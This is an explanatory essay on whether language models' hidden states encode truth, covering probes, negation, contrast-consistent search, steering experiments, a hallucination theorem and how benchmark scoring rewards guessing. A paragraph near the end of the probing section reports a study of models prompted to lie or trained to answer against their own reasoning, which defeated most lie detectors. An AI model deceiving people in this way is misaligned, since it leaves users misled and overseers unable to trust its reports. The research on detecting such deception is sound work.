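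One simple way to make a linear probe is to subtract the average hidden state of the false statements from the average for the true ones. With only the two affirmative sentences, this gives (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4), which points in the direction (1, 2). The probe's score for a hidden state is the state's first number plus twice its second, and a positive score means "true".

| Statement | Hidden state | Score, probe trained on affirmative sentences | Score, probe trained on all four |
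|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −1 − 4 = −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | 1 − 4 = −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | −1 + 4 = 3 | −1 |

The probe labels both negated sentences wrongly. In the affirmative sentences it was trained on, the two numbers always rise and fall together, so the training data could not show that only the first number follows the truth. When the training data includes all four sentences, the true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones average (−1, 0), so the resulting probe gives the second number no weight and labels all four sentences correctly.

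The outcome also depends on how strong the association is. If the second number were 0.5 or −0.5, the affirmative sentences would give the direction (1, 0.5), and "Paris is not in Japan" would correctly get a positive score, 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If it were 1 or −1, both negated sentences would score exactly 0.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler gave this kind of explanation for the failures in *Truth is Universal* (2024). In models of different families and sizes, they found a plane that contains two directions. A general truth direction points from false to true statements, with or without "not". A polarity-sensitive direction points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones, like the second number in the example. A post presenting the paper reports that a classifier built from both directions was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more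 complex lies.

### From early layers to late ones

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had already seen the two signals diverge. They wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and plotted the hidden states of Llama 2 models. Within each set, the true and false statements formed separate groups in the larger models. But in the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the line from false to true ran in opposite directions for statements about cities and for their negations. In later layers the two lines were at right angles, and later still they aligned. Weakening the association in the example from 2 to 1 to 0.5 would produce the same sequence. Marks and Tegmark suggest that close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China", is one feature that could have this effect.

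Probes transferred better when trained on both statements and their opposites. Adding negated sentences about cities to the training data mainly improved accuracy on negated sentences about Spanish words. Transfer without negation was more surprising. Probes trained on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words, in both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. Numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common, so something more general than a single topic must have carried over.

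In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on each of the 32 layers of an instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, using affirmative sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences from layer 4. On the negated versions, their AUC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above every true one. By the middle layers, the probes also worked well on negated sentences. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction for about 10%, close to the ratio of 2² to 1² in the example. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed, each accounted for about 33%, and after that the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane formed by these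 two directions is a stage in the network's processing rather than a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

Layer choice can't explain everything, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on the last layers of LLaMA 30B. Their statements were more varied and often more obscure than sentences about cities, and they used a more flexible probe, which may have had more ways to fit the training data.

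Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the same reversal in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction based on affirmative facts had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, based on both kinds, had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated facts. So even a small network can represent truth in a way that survives negation, but researchers need negated examples to find it.

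For most of that study, though, Vicidomini made false statements by changing a content word ("The Sun is a star", "The Sun is a planet") and deliberately avoided negation, partly because "not" activates the polarity-sensitive direction, which would mix two signals in one measurement. An extra word also shifts the position of every later word, so subtracting one hidden state from the other no longer cancels what the sentences share. Vicidomini regarded the two designs as complementary and tested negated sentences in a separate experiment. Changing a content word is a sensible way to isolate a signal, but "Sun" is also more closely associated with "star" than with "planet", so the affirmative pairs cannot show whether that signal is truth or association, and only the experiment with "not" can help to distinguish the two.

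### Searching for truth without labels

A probe trained on labelled statements depends on what the labellers know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which replaces labels with the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to one.

The method starts from yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes each one out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It records a hidden state for both texts. It then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply learn to tell the two words apart. A linear probe turns the results into two numbers between 0 and 1. These are p⁺, the supposed probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the same for the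 "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to lower the average of this loss:

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards making one of the probabilities small.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
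| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row this is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". The last row has the same loss but leads to "No", so we can't tell from the loss which end of the direction stands for "true". Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy for whichever end scored higher on the test questions when treated as "true".

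"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs (after correcting for a preference for one of the answers) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When wrongly answered questions were placed before the real ones, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is consistent with the hidden states keeping the right answer when the output did not, though the misleading questions had little effect on most of the other models. Several of the datasets asked about the sentiment of a review or the topic of an article, so the averages measure more than factual knowledge.

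### Other features that satisfy the same rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is not the only thing that can satisfy this loss. Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

L = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

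for every question. The probe has a perfect loss and detects nothing but the number of letters. The proof shows only that such a solution exists. A linear probe may be unable to express it, and training may not find it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

In one experiment, researchers gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS then did no better than guessing on whether a review was positive, and many of its training runs produced a probe that perfectly separated "Banana" from "Shed". In another experiment, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of the review, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt also said that everyone copied Alice's answers, which makes her opinion a good guide to how the text continues,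 so this result is less damaging than it sounds. In a subtler prompt, Alice correctly answered questions about a text's topic unless the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers about companies and were accurate on everything else.

The hidden states in the "Banana" experiment still grouped the reviews by sentiment, only less prominently, so the failure lay in the search rather than the representation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, which is their wording, and that CCS then relies on knowledge being the next most prominent. That assumption may be false. Vicidomini searched a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs for the direction in which their true and false members differed most, without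 indicating which pairs contained "not". The resulting direction was almost identical to the polarity-sensitive direction (cosine 0.959, where 1 is a perfect match), but its cosine with the general truth direction was only 0.157.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more consistency rules would solve the problem. They expect models to represent the beliefs of many kinds of writer, much as the persona hypothesis proposes, and false beliefs can be consistent too. For example, a flat-Earther's confidence in "The Earth is flat" and in "The Earth is not flat" can sum to one.

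### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

The rule that the probabilities of p and not-p sum to one may also misdescribe what a model has stored. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can lack support for both a claim and its negation. They count a statement as true for the model if its support for the claim reaches some threshold, as false if its support for the negation does, and as neither if both fall short. CCS does not allow for the last case, since its loss penalises any answer near 0.5. An ordinary two-way probe also has to classify such statements as true or false.

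They wrote affirmative and negated statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, along with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their probe combines three classifiers, each of which separates one of the three classes from the other two. It uses every token instead of only the last, because the signal may not last to the end of the sentence. They compared it with two-way probes, including those of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues, on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

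The two-way probes often classified statements about invented cities as true or false with high confidence, and they transferred poorly from one subject to another. The three-way probe did better on both counts. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so they did not lie on a single axis.

The comparison somewhat favours the new probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained the two-way probes only on true and false statements and let them abstain when uncertain, so these probes had to recognise a class they had seen no examples of. A probe might also identify "Staakess" as a strange name without measuring whether the model has any support for the claim. Real towns too obscure to appear in the training text would be a fairer test, and the researchers also recommend more natural examples.

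They also raise a more general problem with labels. A researcher can check a map and label "Bissau is in Congo" as false. But if the model has never learned where Bissau is, this label trains the probe to find a signal that isn't there, and the probe may learn to detect something else that happens to match the labels.

### Unfamiliar tasks and wording

A truth direction that survives negation can still fail when statements change in other ways. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". On lists of five cities, its AUC was 0.57, barely better than guessing, although a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and those trained on two had an AUC below 0.65 on sums with three. The researchers did not check whether the model itself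 could tell which statements were true. If it had not worked out the answer by the end of a statement, the probe would have had no signal of truth to detect.

The prompt changed the truth direction even for simple facts. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement about a city, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question. This counts against the idea that a model uses one fixed direction for every purpose. However, with such questions in the prompt, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred to simple facts with an average AUC of 0.96, far better than without them. Asking for a judgement may therefore lead the model to represent correctness more uniformly.

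Several other studies have found similar limits. According to Poulis and colleagues, Haller and others (2025) also found that probes are fragile when the wording of statements is corrupted, and Junteng Liu and others (2024) found that training a probe on more than 40 datasets improved its transfer to new ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Orgad and others that signals of truthfulness are concentrated in the words that give the answer and generalise poorly between datasets.

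Vicidomini's results suggest that part of the problem is using only one direction. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction had an AUC of 0.938 for 45 pairs of very common facts and 0.792 for facts from CounterFact. The model could produce only 32% of the CounterFact facts when asked to complete them, which may explain much of the drop. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, the single direction's AUC fell to 0.638, but a probe using the whole hidden state reached 0.841. Vicidomini infers that the direction of truth varies with the subject, so any single direction is a compromise across subjects.

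### Truth, plausibility or agreement with common text

A successful probe might be detecting truth, how probable the sentence is as text, or how well the claim agrees with what people usually write. Negated statements help rule out probability, because false statements with "not" are often more probable than true ones, as BERT's completions showed. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and the string probability that the largest Llama 2 model assigned. It was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones, and 0.95 and −0.89 for statements about Spanish words. They also trained probes on non-factual text that ended with either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where false statements tended to be more probable. A probe that labels both plain and negated statements correctly must therefore use something other than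 string probability.

Agreement with common text is much harder to rule out. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a network in an artificial world, and it detected disagreement with the most common version of a statement. A model that did the same, and reversed the result after "not", would pass every test of negation on subjects where most writers are right. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from features such as "commonly believed".

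Researchers could distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks common text by testing popular myths, such as "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", with and without "not". A probe that tracks common text would label the affirmative version true and the negated one false. The existing results on myths are hard to interpret. Farquhar and colleagues tested CCS and similar methods on TruthfulQA with Chinchilla. The methods were inaccurate with a plain prompt and did better when the prompt asked for questions to be interpreted literally and answered without falling for myths. Vicidomini's 0.841 came from a dataset that included TruthfulQA, but *Judging by the Cover* found that a classifier can separate many of TruthfulQA's true and false answers by surface features alone.

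A signal that survives negation shows that the model has combined what it stored about a subject such as Paris with the word "not". Current evidence shows at most that hidden states carry a signal of whether a statement agrees with what the model has learned. This is a signal of truth only where the training text was right.

### Does the model use the signal?

Changing a model's hidden states can show that it uses the signal, which a probe's accuracy cannot. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 13B a prompt with a few statements labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a space for the label. They then replaced individual hidden states with those from the same prompt, but with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Replacements over the statement's last word and full stop made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", so they looked for the truth direction there.

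Next, they steered the model by adding that direction to the hidden states of false statements, and measured the change in D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE":

effect = (D for false statements after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. The researchers also subtracted the direction from true statements and measured the opposite effect. All the test statements were about Spanish words, so a direction learned from statements about cities was tested on a new subject. The table shows results for directions found by subtracting averages, as in the two-number example.

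| Text used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely non-factual text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

When negated statements were included, the direction had a large effect on the model's verdicts. A probe's accuracy predicted these effects poorly. Logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a probe, classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but its direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52 on the 13-billion-parameter model.

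The direction in the last row, taken from non-factual text, was a bad classifier of truth in general, yet it had an effect of about 0.7 in one column for each model. Such interventions are therefore easy to over-interpret. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the effect occurred because true statements about Spanish words are also highly probable. They ran the test only on affirmative statements, where truth and probability go together. Repeating it on negated statements would show whether the direction was changing truth or probability.

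Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a stricter control. They changed the hidden state just before the last part of a statement, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and compared the effect on the correct word with the effect on a random one. On their scale, the three-way probe's "true" direction had an effect of 0.439, the direction of Bürger and colleagues 0.411, and the simple difference between averages 0.155. The direction of Bürger and colleagues thus influenced the output almost as much as the three-way probe's, even though it transferred poorly as a classifier. It is reasonable to call a direction the model's own signal of truth only if it both transfers well as a classifier and influences the output.

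The most demanding case is a model whose output contradicts what it has stored. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 31 open models, with up to a trillion parameters, whose prompts gave them instructions or motives to lie. The detectors generally worked better on more capable models. Cooney then tested them on 13 models trained to give answers that contradicted their private reasoning. Every detector based on hidden states or output probabilities became much less accurate. Only a detector that read the reasoning remained strong, with an average accuracy of 82% over lies and honest answers, partly because Cooney had used that same reasoning to determine what the models believed.

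## Must a model that cannot tell valid from invalid answers state falsehoods?

A model can also state a falsehood because it never learned the answer, in which case the falsehood contradicts nothing it has stored. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, pretraining leads to such errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof links the errors a model generates to the errors it would make when sorting valid answers from invalid ones. The proof formalises a worry that Kassner and Schütze raised about BERT.

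### The Is-It-Valid problem

The proof concerns a finite set of plausible texts, such as all the sentences that could give someone's birthday. Each text belongs either to V, the set of valid texts, or to E, the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are the sizes of these sets. Real text follows a distribution p, which never produces an error. The base model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E.

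The Is-It-Valid problem is a classification task on the same texts. Half of the examples are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors picked at random, with every error equally likely. To turn the language model into a classifier, Kalai and colleagues label a text valid if the model gives it a string probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The share of examples that this classifier gets wrong is err_iiv. For any p without errors and any base model, they prove that

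err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. For birthdays it is 1/364. The last term, δ, is |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|. δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at that one cut-off, and it is zero if the model generates texts in A exactly as often as they occur in real text.

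Suppose that real text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and a model has learned 800 of them. There are 1,000 valid sentences and 364,000 errors, so the cut-off is 1/364,000. The model gives each learned birthday a probability of 1/1,000, far above the cut-off. It has no information about the other 200 birthdays, so for each of those people it spreads 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365,000, just below the cut-off.

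The classifier therefore labels 200 true sentences as errors. They make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The model and real text both give the 800 learned sentences a total probability of 0.8, so δ is zero, and

err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 1,000/364,000 − 0 ≈ 0.197

The model's actual error rate is slightly higher, at 0.2 × 364/365 ≈ 0.199. It writes about one of the 200 people 20% of the time, and it picks a wrong date in 364 out of 365 of those cases.

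### Why the inequality holds

The proof treats texts above and below the cut-off separately.

1. Take an error above the cut-off, which the classifier wrongly labels valid. It makes up 1/(2|E|) of the classification test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. It therefore adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
2. Now take the valid texts below the cut-off, which the classifier wrongly labels errors. If they make up a share b of real text, they add b/2 to err_iiv, because valid texts are half of the test.
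3. Real text contains no errors, so b is the share of all real text that falls below the cut-off. By the definition of δ, the model generates texts from below the cut-off with a probability of at least b − δ.
4. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on errors.
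5. Adding the contributions from above and below the cut-off gives the inequality.

The model in the example could avoid all errors by never mentioning the 200 people. It would then give the 800 learned sentences a total probability of 1, compared with 0.8 in real text. δ would be 0.2, and the inequality would no longer guarantee any errors. But pretraining discourages this, because the penalty for a text grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero.

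Kalai and colleagues make the point more generally by showing that δ equals the rate at which the training penalty changes when one scales all the probabilities in A up or down together. If δ is not zero, some scaling would lower the penalty, so a network flexible enough to make it should end up with a small δ. As evidence they cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

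The theorem therefore does not make hallucination inevitable for every language model. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates, though it predicts text very poorly. It looks up answers to a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know".

A version for prompts replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of invalid ones. This is no help with true-or-false questions, where the ratio is at least 1. For questions with C options and exactly one right answer, they prove a different bound:

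err ≥ 2 (1 − 1/C) · opt

Here opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given kind could reach, whatever its parameters and cut-off. One such kind is the trigram model, an older language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", it makes the same prediction whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so it must choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time.

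The same reasoning applies to a model that ignores "not". Given "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a", with "bird" and "tree" as the options, it treats both prompts alike. Each word is correct for one prompt and wrong for the other, so opt is 1/2 and C is 2, which makes the error rate at least 1/2. BERT's scores on Ettinger's simple sentences, 100% without "not" and 0% with it, average 50%.

### Facts that appear once in training

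A birthday follows no pattern, so a model cannot work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary, meaning that the right answer to each question is random and independent of the others. A model can answer reliably only if it has seen the answer, so its error rate depends on how often it is asked about facts missing from its training text.

A method due to Alan Turing uses the training text to estimate how often a new statement will give a birthday that the text does not contain. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If we removed one birthday statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text did not contain that person's birthday. The next birthday statement someone writes is in almost the same position, so there is about a 20% chance that the training text does not contain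 that person's birthday.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. They use the facts that appear once only to estimate how many facts are missing from the training text. The result does not mean that models fail on the facts that appear once, and a model may have memorised all of those.

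The full result has correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, here 364. If sr is 0.2, δ is zero and N is 100 million, the guaranteed error rate is

0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0 ≈ 0.18

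With only a million statements it would be about 0.08, so "at least 20%" is an approximation for very large texts. That figure should still be close to the truth, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen, guesses at random on the rest, and has an error rate of at most about sr.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove these errors. A calibrated model learns to give that response to a question about as often as writers do. But writers say they don't know when they lack the answer themselves, and they may know a birthday that is missing from the model's training text.

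Models also make errors on tasks that follow a clear rule, such as spelling. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same developer, spelled out the word and reliably counted one D. Kalai and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-V3's error came from the model rather than from missing information. Counting letters is hard for these models partly because they process tokens, such as "EEP", instead of letters.

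### What the theorem leaves open

The result assumes that the training text is valid, so bad text cannot be the whole explanation for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text to raise the error rate further, but they do not analyse this formally. The omission matters for popular myths, because the Is-It-Valid classifier will label a myth valid if enough writers repeat it. The proof would still work if "valid" meant whatever the training text contains, but it would then be about departures from the text rather than from the truth.

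Most facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. A model that has never read about Anatoly Alexine could guess from his name that he was born in Russia, and Moscow would be a sensible guess for the city. The singleton rate may therefore overstate the errors on birthplaces. It also applies to questions that ask about people as often as the training text discusses them, and users may ask about obscure people more or less often than that.

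*Innovation* (2026) examines similar assumptions in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 forerunner of the theorem. The forerunner assumes that all statements missing from the training text are about equally likely to be true, although one variant lets their probabilities differ by a fixed factor. One version of its bound weakens as the training text grows, and guarantees nothing once the text is large enough relative to the number of missing statements. Kalai and Vempala remove this dependence on size by adding an assumption about probabilities.

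A separate line of theory shows that learning only from valid examples doesn't always lead to errors when calibration isn't required. In this setting, an algorithm sees one valid string after another from an unknown language and has to produce new valid strings. As Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) recount in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any countable collection of possible languages, some algorithm eventually stops making errors. Their algorithm could do so while producing only a vanishing share of the language, much like the model that never mentions the 200 people. Panigrahi and colleagues show that some larger, uncountable collections do force errors. For every error rate above 0 and up to 1, they construct a collection for which that rate is the lowest an algorithm can achieve. These languages contain no facts, so the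 results do not predict how often a chatbot will be wrong.

The classifier in the theorem is narrower than the name "Is-It-Valid" suggests, because it classifies a text only by its string probability, which is different from confidence that the text is true. A model could fail the Is-It-Valid problem even though its hidden states, or its answers to direct questions, separate true claims from false ones. If it is a calibrated base model, it will still produce errors, because it generates text according to string probabilities. Post-training can change that by teaching the model to use any other information it has, and to decline to answer when it has none.

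### Why grading rewards guessing

Hallucinations persist after post-training, and Kalai and colleagues blame this partly on how developers and researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that has the same information but admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed used this kind of scoring.

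*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a revised version of the work, published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right can expect

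q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

points, which is positive only when q is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the random guess at a birthday has an expected score of about −2.99.

To test the effect on incentives, Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with a simple safeguard. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the question included the scoring rule for errors, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

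The experiment shows which method a given scoring rule would favour, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from scoring or whether developers would train different models if the benchmarks changed. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges in its summary that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The remedy also works only if a model can estimate its chance of being right, which is an empirical question.

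### How well models classify claims

The simplest way to get such an estimate is to ask the model. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a claim, asked whether it was true, and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. A later variant divides this probability by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so that the score does not fall merely because the model might have started its reply with another word.

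Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, reverse the question. They measure how probable the claim itself is after an introduction such as "The following statement is factually true:", and again after the same introduction with "false". Bayes' rule then gives

P(true | claim) / P(false | claim) = [P(claim | true) / P(claim | false)] × [P(true) / P(false)]

If a claim is three times as probable after the "true" introduction as after the "false" one, and half of all claims are true, the odds are 3 to 1 and the confidence is 0.75. If only one claim in ten is true, the odds fall to 3 × 1/9 = 1/3 and the confidence to 0.25. Because the claim has the same words after both introductions, how common the wording is should affect both probabilities and largely cancel out, whereas it directly affects plain string probability.

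Srey and colleagues tested the method on 48,680 short statements covering the same six topics in eight languages. They used 12 model sizes from three open families: Qwen3 (0.6 to 14 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (0.8 to 9 billion) and Gemma 4 (2 to 12 billion), each in a base and an instruction-trained version. The table gives discrimination, or how well each method ranks true claims above false ones, as an AUC, where 0.5 is chance. To measure calibration error, they sorted the claims into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between each band's confidence and its share of true claims.

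| Source of confidence | Discrimination, English | Discrimination, Hindi | Discrimination, Thai | Discrimination, all eight languages | Calibration error, all eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String probability of the claim | 0.725 | 0.550 | 0.560 | 0.644 | 0.299 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.618 | 0.543 | 0.558 | 0.591 | 0.339 |
| "True" relative to "False" | 0.744 | 0.640 | 0.628 | 0.694 | 0.206 |
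| Bayes' rule with two introductions | 0.778 | 0.581 | 0.601 | 0.689 | 0.115 |

The new method had the lowest average calibration error of the methods tested, but on average it separated true claims from false ones no better than asking the model to choose between "True" and "False".

A method can have low calibration error and still provide little information. If half of the claims are true, a method that reports 0.5 for every claim is perfectly calibrated but provides no information. Srey and colleagues acknowledge that something like this happened in Hindi and Thai, where their method had its lowest calibration errors and its worst discrimination. A constant 0.5 would give an average squared difference between confidence and outcome of 0.25. Their method averaged 0.2405 over all languages, so its confidence scores must have stayed close to 0.5.

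The calculation pushes scores toward 0.5 because it divides the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities by the number of tokens in the claim. For a ten-token claim, this reduces a ratio of 3 to about 1.12, and so a confidence of 0.75 to about 0.53.

Calibration also depends on the share of true claims, which a user seldom knows. When Srey and colleagues varied that share between 10% and 90% but kept assuming it was 50%, the calibration error rose from about 0.1 to as much as 0.4. Discrimination did not change, because the assumption shifts all the scores without reordering them.

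Individual models can do much better than these averages, which include very small models. Qwen3.5 4B's discrimination was 0.879 on one set of held-out English statements, but only 0.570 on their Hindi translations. Srey and colleagues then trained it to give each Hindi claim the same evidence score as its English counterpart, without telling it which claims were true. This raised its score on new Hindi claims to 0.705. Some of the weakness in Hindi seems to have come from the model failing to use information that it could use in English.

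Post-training did not help with this task. Without a chat template, the Bayesian method's average fell from 0.736 on base models to 0.678 on their instruction-trained versions, and the score for choosing between "True" and "False" fell from 0.782 to 0.751. Base models evidently pick up a good deal of information that separates these claims. But string probability alone reached 0.725 in English, so part of that information may be how familiar the words are together. Testing the same methods on negated statements would help show how much.

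These figures cannot be used directly in the inequality of Kalai and colleagues. Their classifier applies a fixed cut-off to string probability, whereas these tests measure ranking at all cut-offs. Their false examples are also drawn from every possible error, while these tests use a limited set of false claims.

### How often models are wrong, and what search changes

The models in the SimpleQA experiment were far larger than those of Srey and colleagues, but they also misjudged when to answer. In one condition, the instructions implied that a model should answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right, and in another the threshold was 90%. Kalai and colleagues report that without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores in both conditions, so each would have done better by never answering. At the 75% threshold, a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a correct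 one gains. A negative score therefore means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, or fewer than 90% at the higher threshold. The models abstained more when the threshold was higher, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

A slightly newer model, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, did similarly according to a second-hand report on the website Live in the Future. The site says the model answered 57% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis. This was the highest accuracy on that test at the time, but the model's hallucination rate was nearly nine in ten. Both figures can be right only if the hallucination rate excludes the questions it answered correctly. In that case, GPT-5.5 answered somewhat under 39% of all the questions incorrectly and declined only a few per cent. The website calls this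 outcome "structurally inevitable", but the theorem does not support so strong a claim, because a model can learn to abstain in post-training. The questions were chosen to test models, so these rates do not show how often users get wrong answers.

A model that can search the web no longer needs to have seen a fact in training, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination. Search does little for errors such as miscounting letters, and some questions have no answer to find, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. When a search fails, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess. When it succeeds, the page it returns becomes part of the prompt, and a false statement in the prompt can draw a model away from a correct answer it would have given, as happened when users pressed Llama with false claims. So the model still has to judge whether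 the page is reliable and whether it answers the question.

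## Can a model trained on testimony track the truth?

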